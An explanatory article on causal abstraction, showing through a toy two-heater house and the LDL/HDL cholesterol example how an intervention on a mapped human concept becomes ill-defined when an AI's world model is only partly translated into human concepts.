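# When an intervention on a human concept is ill-defined in an AI's world model because another human concept was left unmapped

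## Two causal models and a map that covers only some human concepts

Causal abstraction is the study of when a coarse causal model of a system agrees with a more detailed one. A physicist can describe a litre of gas by the motions of its roughly 10²² molecules, or by its temperature and pressure. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, asked when two such descriptions agree about what happens if somebody acts on the system, for instance by heating the gas.

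The same question arises when we compare an AI's model of the world with a person's. Here the AI's detailed causal model is the low-level model, and the person's coarser causal model of the same world is the high-level model. To compare them, we need a function that turns the AI's description into the person's. If that function covers only some of the person's concepts, an intervention on one of those concepts can be ill-defined, which means roughly that it doesn't pick out one change in the AI's model with one result.

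Researchers had been pointing to problems like matching an AI's model to a person's for about a decade before *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) set out a more precise version. An AI that predicts camera footage well may hold information that never appears on camera, such as whether a thief has tampered with the camera. People would like to ask about this in their own terms, and an honest answer requires some translation from the AI's variables into those terms.

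### Structural causal models

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations, where each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of its direct causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) has a gas grill as its example:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the other inputs are 0 or 1. Each equation has the effect on the left and its causes on the right, so the second one does not imply that changing the flame would change the gas level.

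Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model, and endogenous variables get theirs from the model's equations. In the grill model, the exogenous variables are the gas connection, the knob, the igniter and the presence of meat. A context assigns a value to every exogenous variable. If the equations have no cycles, a context determines every endogenous variable. For example, if the gas is connected, the knob is on high, the igniter is pressed and there is meat on the grill, then the gas level is 3, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done. A probability distribution over contexts makes the model probabilistic, because the probability of each outcome is then the total probability of the contexts that produce it.

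In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) add one more component, a set of allowed interventions. These are the interventions that somebody cares about, perhaps because they involve things under that person's control.

An intervention sets a variable from outside by replacing its equation with a constant and leaving every other equation unchanged. Suppose someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match, so that the flame is low whatever the gas level. "Flame = 1" then replaces the equation for the flame. The gas level is still 3, since nothing upstream of the flame has changed, but the meat now comes out rare. The usual notation is do(Flame = 1). Doing nothing also counts as an intervention, the empty one, which replaces no equations.

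The notation doesn't specify how someone would make the change. Rubenstein and colleagues point out that if a variable represents whether a light bulb is emitting light, a person could set it to 0 by flipping the switch or removing the bulb.

Setting a variable can lead to very different probabilities from observing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Cheryl, who has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and, independently, gets a migraine with probability 0.9. On other days both probabilities are 0.1. Bananas do not cause migraines in this model, but eating one is evidence of the deficiency. The probability of a migraine is therefore about 0.65 given that Cheryl ate a banana and about 0.12 given that she did not. If someone instead decides whether she eats a banana without regard to her potassium, that intervention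 cuts the link from the deficiency to the banana, and the probability of a migraine is 0.26 either way.

### The abstraction map

A state of a model assigns a value to every endogenous variable. The abstraction map τ takes each state of the low-level model and returns values for the person's variables.

Christiano and colleagues expected each variable in a person's model to be such a function of the AI's variables. Their example is a diamond in a vault. The person has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values like "inside the vault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The AI may instead have a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. To work out the person's value, one finds the point the diamond occupies and checks which of the person's options it falls under. The person's description is coarser, so many states of the AI's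 model give the same answer.

The probability of a high-level outcome is the total probability of the low-level states that τ maps to it.

The map τ must assign a value to every low-level state, including states that never occur without intervention, because an intervention can force the model into them. But τ translates only states, and the field's two main formal standards, exact transformation and strong abstraction, differ in how they match changes to the AI's model with changes to the person's.

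### A house with two heaters

The running example is a toy, built for this reference and not taken from any published source. An AI has a model of a house with four variables, each either 1 (yes) or 0 (no):

- P: the heat pump is on
- B: an unvented gas burner is on
- C: there is carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas, in the air
- Y: the occupant is warm and well

Two equations do the work:

- C = B
- Y = (P or B) and not C

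So the burner always produces carbon monoxide, and the occupant is warm and well exactly when at least one heater is running and the air is clean. Real burners do not always give off a dangerous amount of the gas, but assuming that this one does simplifies the arithmetic.

P and B copy two background variables, U_P and U_B, which the model does not explain. Without an intervention, P is on with probability 0.5 and B is independently on with probability 0.2, so there are four possible contexts. Because P and B have their own equations instead of being exogenous, an intervention can switch either heater on or off by replacing its equation.

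The person thinks about the same house with three concepts: whether it is heated, whether there is carbon monoxide in it, and whether the occupant is warm and well. The map covers the first and the last. "Heated", written H, means that at least one heater is on, so H = P or B, and Y carries over unchanged:

τ(P, B, C, Y) = (P or B, Y)

The table gives the undisturbed result for each setting of the heaters.

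| P (heat pump) | B (burner) | Probability | H (heated) | C (carbon monoxide) | Y (warm and well) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The map τ returns the columns for H and Y. The column for C comes directly from the AI's model. The person would understand C, but τ does not return it.

Adding up the rows gives a probability of 0.6 that the house is heated, 0.2 that there is carbon monoxide, and 0.4 that the occupant is warm and well. In terms of the person's two covered concepts, the outcomes are "unheated and not well" (0.4), "heated and well" (0.4) and "heated and not well" (0.2). A person who only watched many such houses would find the occupant well in two thirds of the heated ones (0.4/0.6).

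These rows cover four of the sixteen possible states of four yes-or-no variables. Carbon monoxide with the burner off, for example, never occurs unless somebody intervenes, such as by running a car engine in an attached garage. The map also assigns values to H and Y in that state.

Carbon monoxide also shows the difference between observing a variable and setting it. If someone tests the air and finds none, the burner must be off, so only the heat pump could be running, and the occupant is warm and well with probability 0.5. If instead someone installs an extractor that clears the gas whatever the burner does, which is do(C = 0), the burner may still be on and would heat the house harmlessly, so the probability rises to 0.6.

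### Mapped and unmapped concepts

H and Y are mapped variables. Carbon monoxide (C) is an unmapped variable, meaning a human variable to which the abstraction map assigns no value, although its counterpart in the AI's model still varies. The counterpart must vary because if C were stuck at 0 in the AI's model, leaving it out of the map would make no difference. The variable must also be a human one because if people had never heard of carbon monoxide, C would be a low-level detail, like the refrigerant pressure in the heat pump, and the map would not be missing any human concept.

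Formal definitions of abstraction allow for leftover variables like this. In one version, Beckers and Halpern divide the low-level variables into one group for each high-level variable, plus a possibly empty group that belongs to none of them. In the house example, P and B form the group for H, Y forms its own group, and C is left over. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) does the same by assigning leftover variables to a dummy high-level variable with no equation. Under both definitions, a variable can be left over whether or not people have a concept for it.

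Leaving a component out of the map does not show that it is irrelevant. Méloux and colleagues call the irrelevance of excluded components a strong empirical claim that needs testing, and they have some evidence for insisting on the test. They took ten simulated systems with known correct explanations, made deliberately broken versions of those explanations, and tried more than thirty measures of whether an explanation is valid. The only measures that reliably distinguished good explanations from broken ones were causal measures that included a test of the unmapped variables. This suggests that checking the mapped variables alone is a poor test, but the systems were idealised and the researchers built the maps by hand, so the result does not establish how well such measures would work on a large AI model.

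The plainest reason for a partial map is that people specify only the concepts they are interested in. Massidda, Bacciu and Magliacane (2026) study this situation in *Learning Sufficient Extensions of Linear Causal Abstractions*, under the name "partially specified abstractions". In their setting, experts can say which low-level variables make up a treatment and an outcome, but have not defined any other high-level variable. The paper focuses on confounding, where a common cause of two variables makes them move together. Even if the detailed model includes every common cause, the coarse model may not, because low-level variables outside any concept can influence both the treatment and the outcome. The proposed remedy is to search for the missing high-level variables and add them, and for linear models the paper gives an algorithm that finds every minimal way to do so.

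The house example differs a little from that case because carbon monoxide lies on a path from the burner to the occupant, rather than being a common cause of H and Y. The burner is part of what "heated" means.

Other work avoids partial maps by assumption. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) restates the 2021 problem using causal models, but assumes that the AI and its developers share one set of variables, and acknowledges that this sets aside any mismatch between their concepts. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) allows the concepts to differ, but assumes that a linear translation recovers the person's features from the AI's. Both assumptions are reasonable starting points, but they exclude the situation in the house, where the AI has the information, the person has the concept, and nobody has connected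 the two.

### Marginalising a variable

A standard way to remove a variable from a model is to marginalise it, which means dropping it and letting the remaining equations and noise absorb its influence. We can marginalise C out of the AI's model by substituting B for C in the equation for Y. That gives Y = (P or B) and not B, which simplifies to Y = P and not B. The new model has three variables and agrees with the table in every row. It also gives the right answer if someone switches either heater on or off. But it cannot represent the extractor, because it no longer has an equation for C to replace.

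In other cases the dropped variable's influence ends up in the noise. If we remove potassium from Cheryl's model, no remaining variable explains why bananas and migraines are associated, so the background variables behind the two have to be correlated. Rubenstein and colleagues allow correlated noise in their models for this reason.

Leaving C out of τ instead removes C from the person's side, while the AI's model keeps C and its equation. With all three concepts, the person could use the equation "warm and well = heated and no carbon monoxide", which is correct in every row of the table. With only H and Y, carbon monoxide has to go into the noise on Y. That noise is not independent of H, because carbon monoxide is present a third of the time in a heated house but never in an unheated one, where the burner is off.

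## What makes an intervention on a mapped concept ill-defined

Suppose the person wants the house heated. In the high-level model this is do(H = 1). But the AI's model has no variable H. It has a heat pump and a burner, so somebody must choose which to switch on.

The intervention map ω assigns to each low-level intervention the high-level intervention it amounts to, if there is one. Switching on the heat pump guarantees that at least one heater is running, so ω maps do(P = 1) to do(H = 1). This makes do(P = 1) an implementation of do(H = 1). Switching on the burner is another implementation.

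### The definition

A high-level intervention is ill-defined if two of its allowed implementations lead to different results for some mapped variable. In symbols, do(H = 1) is ill-defined if the allowed set contains two low-level interventions i and i′ such that

ω(i) = ω(i′) = do(H = 1), but τ(result of i) ≠ τ(result of i′).

An intervention that fixes both heaters can make H equal 1 in three ways:

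| Implementation | H (heated) | C (carbon monoxide) | Y (warm and well) |
|---|---|---|---|
| do(P = 1, B = 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| do(P = 0, B = 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| do(P = 1, B = 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each row holds in all four contexts, because the background variables affect the house only through P and B, and the intervention replaces the equations for both. So the question "what happens to the occupant if the house is heated?" has two answers, and H alone doesn't determine which applies. The opposite intervention, do(H = 0), is well-defined because both heaters must be off, and the occupant is then cold whatever the air is like.

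Having several implementations does not by itself make an intervention ill-defined. Running the burner alone and running both heaters are different interventions with the same result. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (Rischel and Weichwald, 2021) lists several ways to set the reading of a room thermometer: light a lighter next to it, tape the needle in place, or replace it with a digital one with a coarser display. In a model that covers only the reading and the settings of two air conditioners, the choice of method is harmless because none of these methods changes the air conditioners' settings. The choice would matter if the model also covered whether the room is warm, and turning up the heating were another allowed way to change the reading.

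Whether an intervention is ill-defined depends on which interventions are allowed. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives an extreme case in which the allowed set contains only the empty intervention, and two models that look completely unrelated can still pass as an exact transformation. In the house example, do(H = 1) would then have no implementations, so none could conflict. If the allowed set instead contained only the two settings with the burner on, do(H = 1) would be well-defined and would always poison the occupant.

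Some researchers want an intervention to have the same effect however it is implemented. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) discusses a climate model that summarises wind speeds across the equatorial Pacific in one variable and sea temperatures in another. Its builders required an intervention on the wind variable to have a well-defined effect on the temperature variable, whichever pattern of winds implemented it.

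### When merged values hide a difference

Implementations of an intervention can produce different results because the mapped concept merges low-level values that have different effects. "Heated" merges three heater settings into one value. H doesn't distinguish the pump from the burner, but they affect the occupant differently through carbon monoxide.

*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example with two cheap insurance plans and one expensive one. Claims succeed with probability 0.9 under one cheap plan and 0.1 under the other. If a data scientist records only whether a plan is "cheap" or "expensive", the effect of a cheap plan on the chance of approval has no single value. The abstract invariance condition rules out grouping plans with different effects in this way.

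Averages and totals create the same problem. Total cholesterol adds up two components with opposite effects on the heart. *A Unified Theory of Scale* (Huang, 2026) gives an example from spatial statistics. A zone contains two places of equal weight. Each unit of X adds 2 to Y in one place and nothing in the other. Lowering the zone's average X by 1 could mean lowering X by 1 in both places or by 2 in just one. Average Y falls by 1 if the change is in both places, by 2 if it is only in the place where X affects Y, and not at all if it is only in the other.

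Huang also considers linear models in which each place's outcome depends only on its own X and people may change the places in any way they like. Huang proves that in these models, an intervention on the average is well-defined if and only if X has exactly the same effect in every place. Real effects are rarely exactly equal, so interventions on averages are usually ill-defined.

Even the direction of causation can be ambiguous. *Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) considers four variables, where X₁ influences Y₁ and Y₂ influences X₂. Raising the average of the X's changes the average of the Y's if it is done through X₁, but not if it is done through X₂. Likewise, raising the average of the Y's changes the average of the X's only if it is done through Y₂. In Janzing and Garrido Mejia's opinion, everyday causal talk is often about variables like these averages.

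None of these examples needs an unmapped variable. The house doesn't strictly need one either, since marginalising C leaves no variable unmapped and the pump and the burner still have different effects. The house differs from the other examples because its hidden difference corresponds to a concept the person already has. The data scientist would have to learn a new distinction between cheap plans, but the person in the house knows what carbon monoxide is and lacks only a map that returns it.

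### When an implementation also sets the unmapped variable

Suppose someone switches on the heat pump, switches off the burner, and leaves a car engine running in the attached garage, which is do(P = 1, B = 0, C = 1). The house is heated, so H = 1, but Y = 0. With the same heater settings and no engine running, Y = 1. Y differs because the first implementation sets C directly, not because different heater settings were merged, since P and B have the same values in both.

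The map can't distinguish heating the house from heating it and poisoning the air, because it lacks the concept of carbon monoxide. Spirtes points out in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* that whether an action counts as a manipulation of a given variable depends on which other variables the model includes. In a model with H, C and Y, running the pump and the engine together manipulates both H and C. If the model has only H and Y, the same action counts as an intervention on H, because it sets H and leaves Y to its own equation.

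One can rule out such cases by definition. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka et al., 2015) defines a low-level manipulation as one that changes the variables underlying a concept without directly affecting any others. This excludes the car engine but not the burner, which affects C only indirectly, through the equation C = B.

This kind of disagreement can be very hard to notice. In one of the broken systems that Méloux and colleagues built to test measures of abstraction, an output y is on if m is on, or if exactly one of two unmapped variables, a and b, is on. When a and b agree, y copies m, so setting m to 0 leaves y off. But if a is also flipped, y turns on. The versions of their error measure that never disturbed a and b consistently missed the fault, no matter how many interventions were sampled.

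Each source of disagreement can occur without the other. If the allowed set contains only interventions on the two heaters, nobody can set C directly, but the pump and the burner still lead to different outcomes. Suppose instead that the burner is sealed and vents outdoors, so that C stays at 0 unless somebody intervenes on it. Every heater setting with H = 1 then leaves the occupant warm and well, so merging the settings does no harm, but somebody can still intervene on C by running the car engine, which poisons the occupant.

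### When an unmapped cause is only noise

An unmapped variable can influence a mapped one without making any intervention ill-defined. Suppose that, with the original burner, the only allowed way to heat the house is do(P = 1), which switches on the pump and leaves the burner to do whatever it would have done anyway. The burner still runs with probability 0.2 and produces carbon monoxide when it does, so the occupant is warm and well with probability 0.8. Heating the house is well-defined here because it has one allowed implementation and one result. The person can treat carbon monoxide as a chance event that occurs in a fifth of heated houses.

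The intervention do(B = 1) raises the probability of carbon monoxide from 0.2 to 1 and lowers the probability that the occupant is well from 0.8 to 0. If we also allow this intervention, the "bad luck" depends on how somebody heats the house, so no single noise distribution is right for do(H = 1).

In this house, when H = 1, the equation for Y reduces to Y = not C, so the probability that the occupant is well is one minus the probability of carbon monoxide, whichever implementation someone chooses. Therefore do(H = 1) has a single distribution of results exactly when all its allowed implementations give carbon monoxide the same probability. C can still vary from house to house, as long as the choice of implementation doesn't change its probability.

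This is why modellers can usually leave things out. Rubenstein and colleagues show that someone who cares only about a few variables, and about interventions on those variables, may treat their upstream causes as random fluctuation. This no longer holds once an allowed implementation of an intervention changes one of those causes. Another test by Méloux and colleagues shows how large the difference can be. Their system contains predators, prey and a resource that scales the final number of prey, and the proposed explanation leaves the resource out. The explanation's error was near zero on versions of their measure that never disturbed the resource, and near one on versions that did.

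### Confounding and other failures that look similar

Confounding makes observation misleading, but it doesn't change the effect of an intervention, which still has a single value. Cheryl's bananas are correlated with her migraines but don't cause them, and a randomised experiment would show that.

Randomisation doesn't help with an ill-defined intervention. Suppose an experimenter flips a coin to decide which houses to heat. If the experimenter always heats them with the pump alone, all the occupants of the heated houses will be well, but if the experimenter always uses the burner, none will be. Either result is repeatable, and the data from one method alone won't show that the result depends on how the houses were heated. Spirtes makes this point with two unrelated binary variables and a third that records only whether they differ. An experimenter could change the third by flipping either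 of the others, and because the set-up is symmetrical, neither is the more natural choice.

The two problems interact. Without intervention, two thirds of heated houses have a well occupant. Heating houses with the pump alone raises that fraction to 1, and heating them with the burner alone lowers it to 0. A person who compares either result with two thirds might suspect a hidden common cause, even though in the AI's model the two heaters are independent and no background variable affects Y except through them. If the person instead picked heater settings at random in the proportions found among heated houses (four sixths pump only, one sixth burner only, one sixth both), the experiment would also give two thirds, and the person would no longer have this reason to suspect a common cause.

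*Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding* (Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2024) proves that this happens more generally. In its example, two identical shops each sell one product at a price of 1 and another at a price of 3, and their owners want to know how total sales affect revenue. One owner lets the mix of products vary as it normally does at each level of sales. The other watches how much of the first product sells and adjusts the advertising for the second to reach a target total. If sales of both products vary equally, the first owner finds that an extra sale brings in 2 on average, which matches the shops' ordinary records. The second owner finds 3 and concludes that the records are confounded. Conversely, when the detailed variables really are confounded, some ways of implementing the intervention can make the totals look unconfounded.

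A careless definition of the intervention can even suggest a causal effect where none exists. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) considers an "intervention" on a total that only selects cases where the total has the right value. If the components don't affect the outcome but share a common cause with it, the total will appear to affect the outcome.

An intervention can be well-defined even if its effect varies with context. Under do(P = 1), the occupant is well when the burner is off and ill when it is on, but the intervention is implemented the same way in both cases. Similarly, finding that a drug helps some patients and not others doesn't show that "taking the drug" is ambiguous.

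Some low-level interventions have no high-level image. Beckers and colleagues note that an intervention on the detailed variables may be only a partial intervention on the coarse one. If the person's concept were the number of heaters running, do(P = 1) would rule out zero but leave one and two both possible. This restricts the number without setting it, so ω cannot map it to any high-level intervention. Here the person has no way to express the change in their vocabulary, whereas in the ill-defined case they would express two different changes in the same way.

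A high-level intervention can also have no implementation, whereas an ill-defined one has too many. With a fixed amount of gas in a container, nobody can change the temperature while holding pressure and volume constant, and Beckers and colleagues doubt that such an intervention means anything. The forum post *but where do the variables of my causal model come from*, a plain-language account of exact transformations, explains that this is why the standard requires at least one implementation for every high-level intervention. Without one, the intervention doesn't correspond to anything a person could physically do.

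### Implementations that agree only on average

In the definition, different "results" could mean different probabilities or different outcomes on a particular occasion. For example, the burner could be replaced with a second heat pump, so that there is one pump upstairs and one downstairs and neither gives off any gas. The occupant sleeps upstairs or downstairs with equal probability and is warm only if the pump on that floor is running. Running only the upstairs pump keeps the occupant warm with probability 0.5, and so does running only the downstairs one, but on any particular night exactly one of these would work.

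The two implementations give the same probability distribution over the mapped variables but different outcomes in every context, so whether they agree depends on which of these counts as the result. Spirtes notes more generally that a manipulation can change every individual's value without changing the distribution across the population. Agreement in every context guarantees agreement in distribution, but the reverse doesn't hold, so comparing contexts is the stricter test. Huang uses this test, requiring agreement for all values of the noise. Strong abstraction also compares contexts, while exact transformation compares distributions.

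Beckers and Halpern object that a convenient choice of distribution can hide real differences between models, and they introduced uniform transformations partly to prevent this. The house with two pumps is an example. If the occupant sleeps upstairs on 60% of nights, the upstairs pump succeeds with probability 0.6 and the downstairs one with probability 0.4, so they no longer agree as they did when the occupant's habits happened to make the probabilities equal.

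Still, the looser test is sometimes the right one. An energy company planning for a million such houses needs only the distribution, as long as the habits don't change, but someone who has to keep this occupant warm tonight needs to know which pump. With the original burner, the choice of test makes no difference, because running the pump alone and running the burner alone give different results in every context.

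### Effects that never reach a mapped variable

Suppose finally that the house has its heat pump and its gas burner again, but the burner's flue leads into the neighbour's flat. The burner now fills that flat with carbon monoxide and leaves the occupant's air clean. All three heater settings make H equal 1 and keep the occupant warm and well. So do(H = 1) is well-defined, in distribution and in every context, although some of its implementations poison the neighbour.

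The carbon monoxide next door is unmapped and affects only the neighbour's health, which is also unmapped. Leaving both out is correct for predicting what happens to the occupant, and Rubenstein and colleagues prove that a modeller may ignore such downstream effects. Better testing of the mapped outcomes would not reveal the omission. Even the test that Méloux and colleagues recommend, which deliberately disturbs the unmapped variables, would miss it because it scores only the mapped ones.

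If the person adds the neighbour's health to the map, do(H = 1) becomes ill-defined because the pump and the burner now differ in a mapped variable, even though neither the house nor the AI's model has changed. So if a check finds no conflict between implementations, they may agree on everything the person cares about, or only on the part the map covers.

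## The cholesterol case and the dispute over well-defined treatments

Blood carries cholesterol in two main kinds of particle, low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL). High LDL promotes heart disease and high HDL protects against it. In the standard example of an ill-defined intervention, total cholesterol is the sum of the two. Two diets may raise the total by the same amount, one by raising LDL and the other by raising HDL, and have opposite effects on the heart.

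Rubenstein and colleagues present the cholesterol case as history. In their account, researchers thought total cholesterol was an important cause of heart disease and assigned patients to diets that raised or lowered it. Some experiments found that a higher total reduced heart disease, and others found the opposite. Weichwald and Peters (2020), in *Causality in cognitive neuroscience*, say only that the ambiguity partly explains the old debate over high-cholesterol diets. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, call the example hypothetical, though the later papers cite them for it. The example's logic doesn't depend on why those trials disagreed.

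### A linear version

Sources word the signs differently. Rubenstein and colleagues write that LDL has a "negative" effect on heart disease, apparently meaning a harmful one. Weichwald and Peters use the equation D = HDL − LDL + noise and call D "disease", which taken literally makes HDL the harmful kind. Here a higher score means more disease, so their equation changes sign:

disease = LDL − HDL + noise

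Suppose a patient has an LDL level of 3 and an HDL level of 2, in arbitrary units, and a doctor wants to raise the total from 5 to 6.

| Change | LDL | HDL | Total | Disease score before noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Raise LDL by 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Raise HDL by 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Raise each by 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 6 | 1 |

The same intervention on total cholesterol can make the patient worse, better or no different, because the disease score also depends on HDL. Substituting LDL = total − HDL into the equation gives disease = total − 2 × HDL + noise. If HDL and LDL can each take any value from zero up, a total of 6 is compatible with every score from −6 to 6 before noise.

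Weichwald and Peters contrast this with a case where both kinds of cholesterol affect disease in the same way. If disease were LDL + HDL + noise, every patient with a total of 6 would have a disease score of 6 before noise, regardless of how much of the total was LDL or HDL.

Observational data would not settle the matter either. If LDL and HDL vary independently and equally widely across patients, total cholesterol has no correlation with disease, because their opposite effects cancel. A survey would make cholesterol look harmless, although LDL and HDL both affect disease.

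### Ambiguous manipulations

Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation of a variable ambiguous when fixing that variable's value leaves the values of its underlying causes open. In the house, do(H = 1) is ambiguous because it leaves open which heater is on, while do(H = 0) is not. An ambiguous manipulation can still have what they call a determinate effect on a particular outcome, meaning that every way of carrying it out gives the same result. The effect of do(H = 1) is indeterminate when the pump and the burner give different results. Their definition doesn't cover the car engine, which poisons the occupant without changing either heater.

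Their own example uses high and low levels. HDL is high with probability 0.2 and LDL is independently high with probability 0.4.

| HDL | LDL | Total | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

The probability of heart disease across the whole population is 0.484. Setting total cholesterol to "medium" could lower it to 0.1 or raise it to 0.8.

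Spirtes and Scheines consider four ways to answer the question of what a medium level of total cholesterol does to the heart: give the whole range of possible effects, put probabilities on the underlying levels, say "can't tell", or give just one of the possible effects. They reject the last as misleading unless it comes with a warning that another method of setting total cholesterol could give a completely different result. Yet a randomised trial of total cholesterol would produce a single value without that warning.

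They then ask what a researcher can still learn from observation. They add two other diseases, one caused by HDL (Disease 1) and one by LDL (Disease 2). The researcher measures Disease 1, Disease 2, total cholesterol and heart disease, but not LDL or HDL, and allows for hidden common causes. The researcher makes two standard assumptions. The causal Markov assumption holds that a variable is independent of its non-effects once its direct causes are known, if the model includes all common causes. Faithfulness holds that independences in the data come from the causal structure, not numerical coincidence.

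Four measured variables give twelve questions of the form "does manipulating this one affect that one?" The table shows how many have a definite answer.

| Case | Assuming no manipulation is ambiguous | Allowing ambiguous manipulations |
|---|---|---|
| LDL and HDL have opposite effects on the heart | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Only the total matters to the heart | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

A researcher who allows for ambiguous manipulations loses some right answers along with the wrong ones, because they can't tell which measured variables are sums of others. If they assumed instead that no manipulation is ambiguous, they would wrongly conclude that total cholesterol has no effect on Disease 1. Someone could raise the total by raising HDL, which raises the probability of Disease 1 from 0.2 to 0.9. But they would also correctly conclude that heart disease has no effect on Disease 1.

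In the second row, the probability of heart disease is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.8 for a low, medium or high total, however the total is made up. Even a researcher who allows for ambiguity can then conclude that setting the total to a given level produces the rate of heart disease already observed at that level. The evidence is that, once the total is known, the other two diseases do not help predict heart disease. They do help when LDL and HDL have opposite effects, because a patient with a medium total and Disease 1 probably has high HDL.

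A similar check would work in the house example if the person could also read the gas meter. Every occupant is well in the heated houses that use no gas, and none is well in the heated houses that use gas. The person could infer from this that "heated" covers two different things before anyone mentioned carbon monoxide. With only H and Y, the person has no third variable to reveal the difference.

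This result has two limits. A determinate effect requires two probabilities to be exactly equal, so Spirtes and Scheines had to relax the faithfulness assumption, which normally rules out such an equality as a coincidence. They also found cases where reinterpreting the output of their existing algorithms could not make it correct. In every such case they examined, the data contained a sign that something was wrong, but they had no proof that it always would.

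### A fault in the relation between two models

Rubenstein and colleagues suggest that ambiguous manipulations arise when someone applies an inexact transformation to a model. A model in which total cholesterol causes heart disease is not an exact transformation of the model with LDL and HDL, because no way of matching their interventions makes the results the same. Weichwald and Peters describe the test for exactness as a comparison of two ways to predict disease. One can choose LDL and HDL levels that add up to the desired total and predict disease from those, or set the total directly in the coarse model. For cholesterol, the first method gives different answers depending on the levels chosen, while the second gives only one, so they can't always match.

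This places the fault in the relation between the two models. The sum of LDL and HDL is a good quantity to measure, and it would be a good cause if the two affected the heart in the same way. It fails as a cause for this outcome and this range of diets, so Rubenstein and colleagues conclude that anyone reasoning about the causes of heart disease must consider LDL and HDL separately.

### Is the question at fault?

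Epidemiologists have had the same argument about "versions" of a treatment. Their usual framework gives each person one potential outcome under each exposure. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* explains that this requires an exposure to have the same effect on a person however they came to be exposed. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* states the requirement more loosely, allowing different versions as long as their effects don't differ meaningfully. Epidemiologists often call this requirement consistency.

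In 2008 the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and S. L. Taubman argued that studies of obesity and mortality violate it. They held that a causal claim is meaningful only if it specifies an intervention, and that different ways of changing a person's body mass index may lead to different chances of dying, even if the resulting index is the same. "The effect of obesity on mortality" therefore has no single value until somebody specifies how the weight is to change. Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, quotes their argument in order to oppose it.

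Hernán's remedy is to keep specifying the treatment until any remaining vagueness makes no difference. In a later article, he asks whether drinking fresh water kills. The question becomes answerable if we specify that the water comes from London's Broad Street pump, which spread cholera in 1854.

A treatment with several versions can still be useful. VanderWeele and Hernán (2013), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, include the case where a detailed treatment is coarsened into a simpler one, as when LDL and HDL are combined into total cholesterol. They give conditions for estimating an overall effect and describe settings where ignoring the versions does no harm. One can also fix in advance how often each version occurs. In the example with high and low levels, producing a medium total through LDL half the time and through HDL the other half gives heart disease with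 probability 0.45. This is a well-defined effect of the policy, though neither method alone gives a probability of 0.45.

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed the do notation, replies that critics like Hernán confuse a state with the means of producing it. In Pearl's account, do(obesity = x) stands for a minimal change that sets obesity to x and leaves everything else intact, including how the body responds to obesity. Diet and exercise may also affect survival in other ways, but those are side effects that a researcher can study separately with do(diet) and do(exercise). In *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference*, Pearl argues that consistency is a theorem in the logic of counterfactuals and holds even when versions of a treatment have side effects on the outcome.

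Pearl also argues that Hernán and Taubman's standard would rule out too much. Different ways of lowering blood pressure have different consequences, so by that standard blood pressure would have no well-defined effect on any organ, and it would be hard to explain why doctors measure it. Nobody can change the pressure in a tyre without changing its volume, temperature or amount of air, but it still makes sense to ask how tyre pressure affects the ride.

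Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, applies the idea to diets that lower cholesterol. Suppose a diet affects life expectancy only through cholesterol, and all the effects are linear. The diet's effect on life expectancy is then its effect on cholesterol multiplied by the effect of cholesterol on life expectancy. If cholesterol has no effect on life expectancy, no diet of this kind can raise it, including diets that nobody has tried. If a diet raises life expectancy by more than this product, the extra must come from side effects.

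### Testing the arguments on cholesterol

Pearl's reply works well for LDL. Suppose a drug lowers LDL by 1 but also raises blood pressure, which adds 0.4 to the disease score. The score falls by only 0.6, but lowering LDL still accounts for a fall of 1. LDL appears in the equation for disease, so that equation determines the effect of changing LDL, whatever else the drug does.

Total cholesterol doesn't appear in the equation for the disease score. If a modeller replaces the definition of the total with "total = 6", LDL, HDL and the disease score keep their old values, and the total is no longer the sum of LDL and HDL. To change the total and keep it equal to that sum, the modeller must change LDL or HDL, and requiring a "minimal" change doesn't determine which. If "minimal" means changing as few variables as possible, raising LDL and raising HDL are tied, but they give scores of 2 and 0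 respectively. If it means moving the shortest straight-line distance, both rise by 0.5 and the score is 1. Deleting LDL and HDL from the model would make do(total = 6) computable again, but the answer would depend on how LDL and HDL happened to vary in the data.

Another of Pearl's papers, *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals* (2017), supports this objection. Pearl notes that the do operator is not defined for "either-or" actions, such as painting a wall green or purple, and calls the missing definition a wise warning of ambiguity. Setting the total to 6 is such an action, since it means setting LDL to 4 and HDL to 2, or both to 3, or using any other pair of values that adds up to 6.

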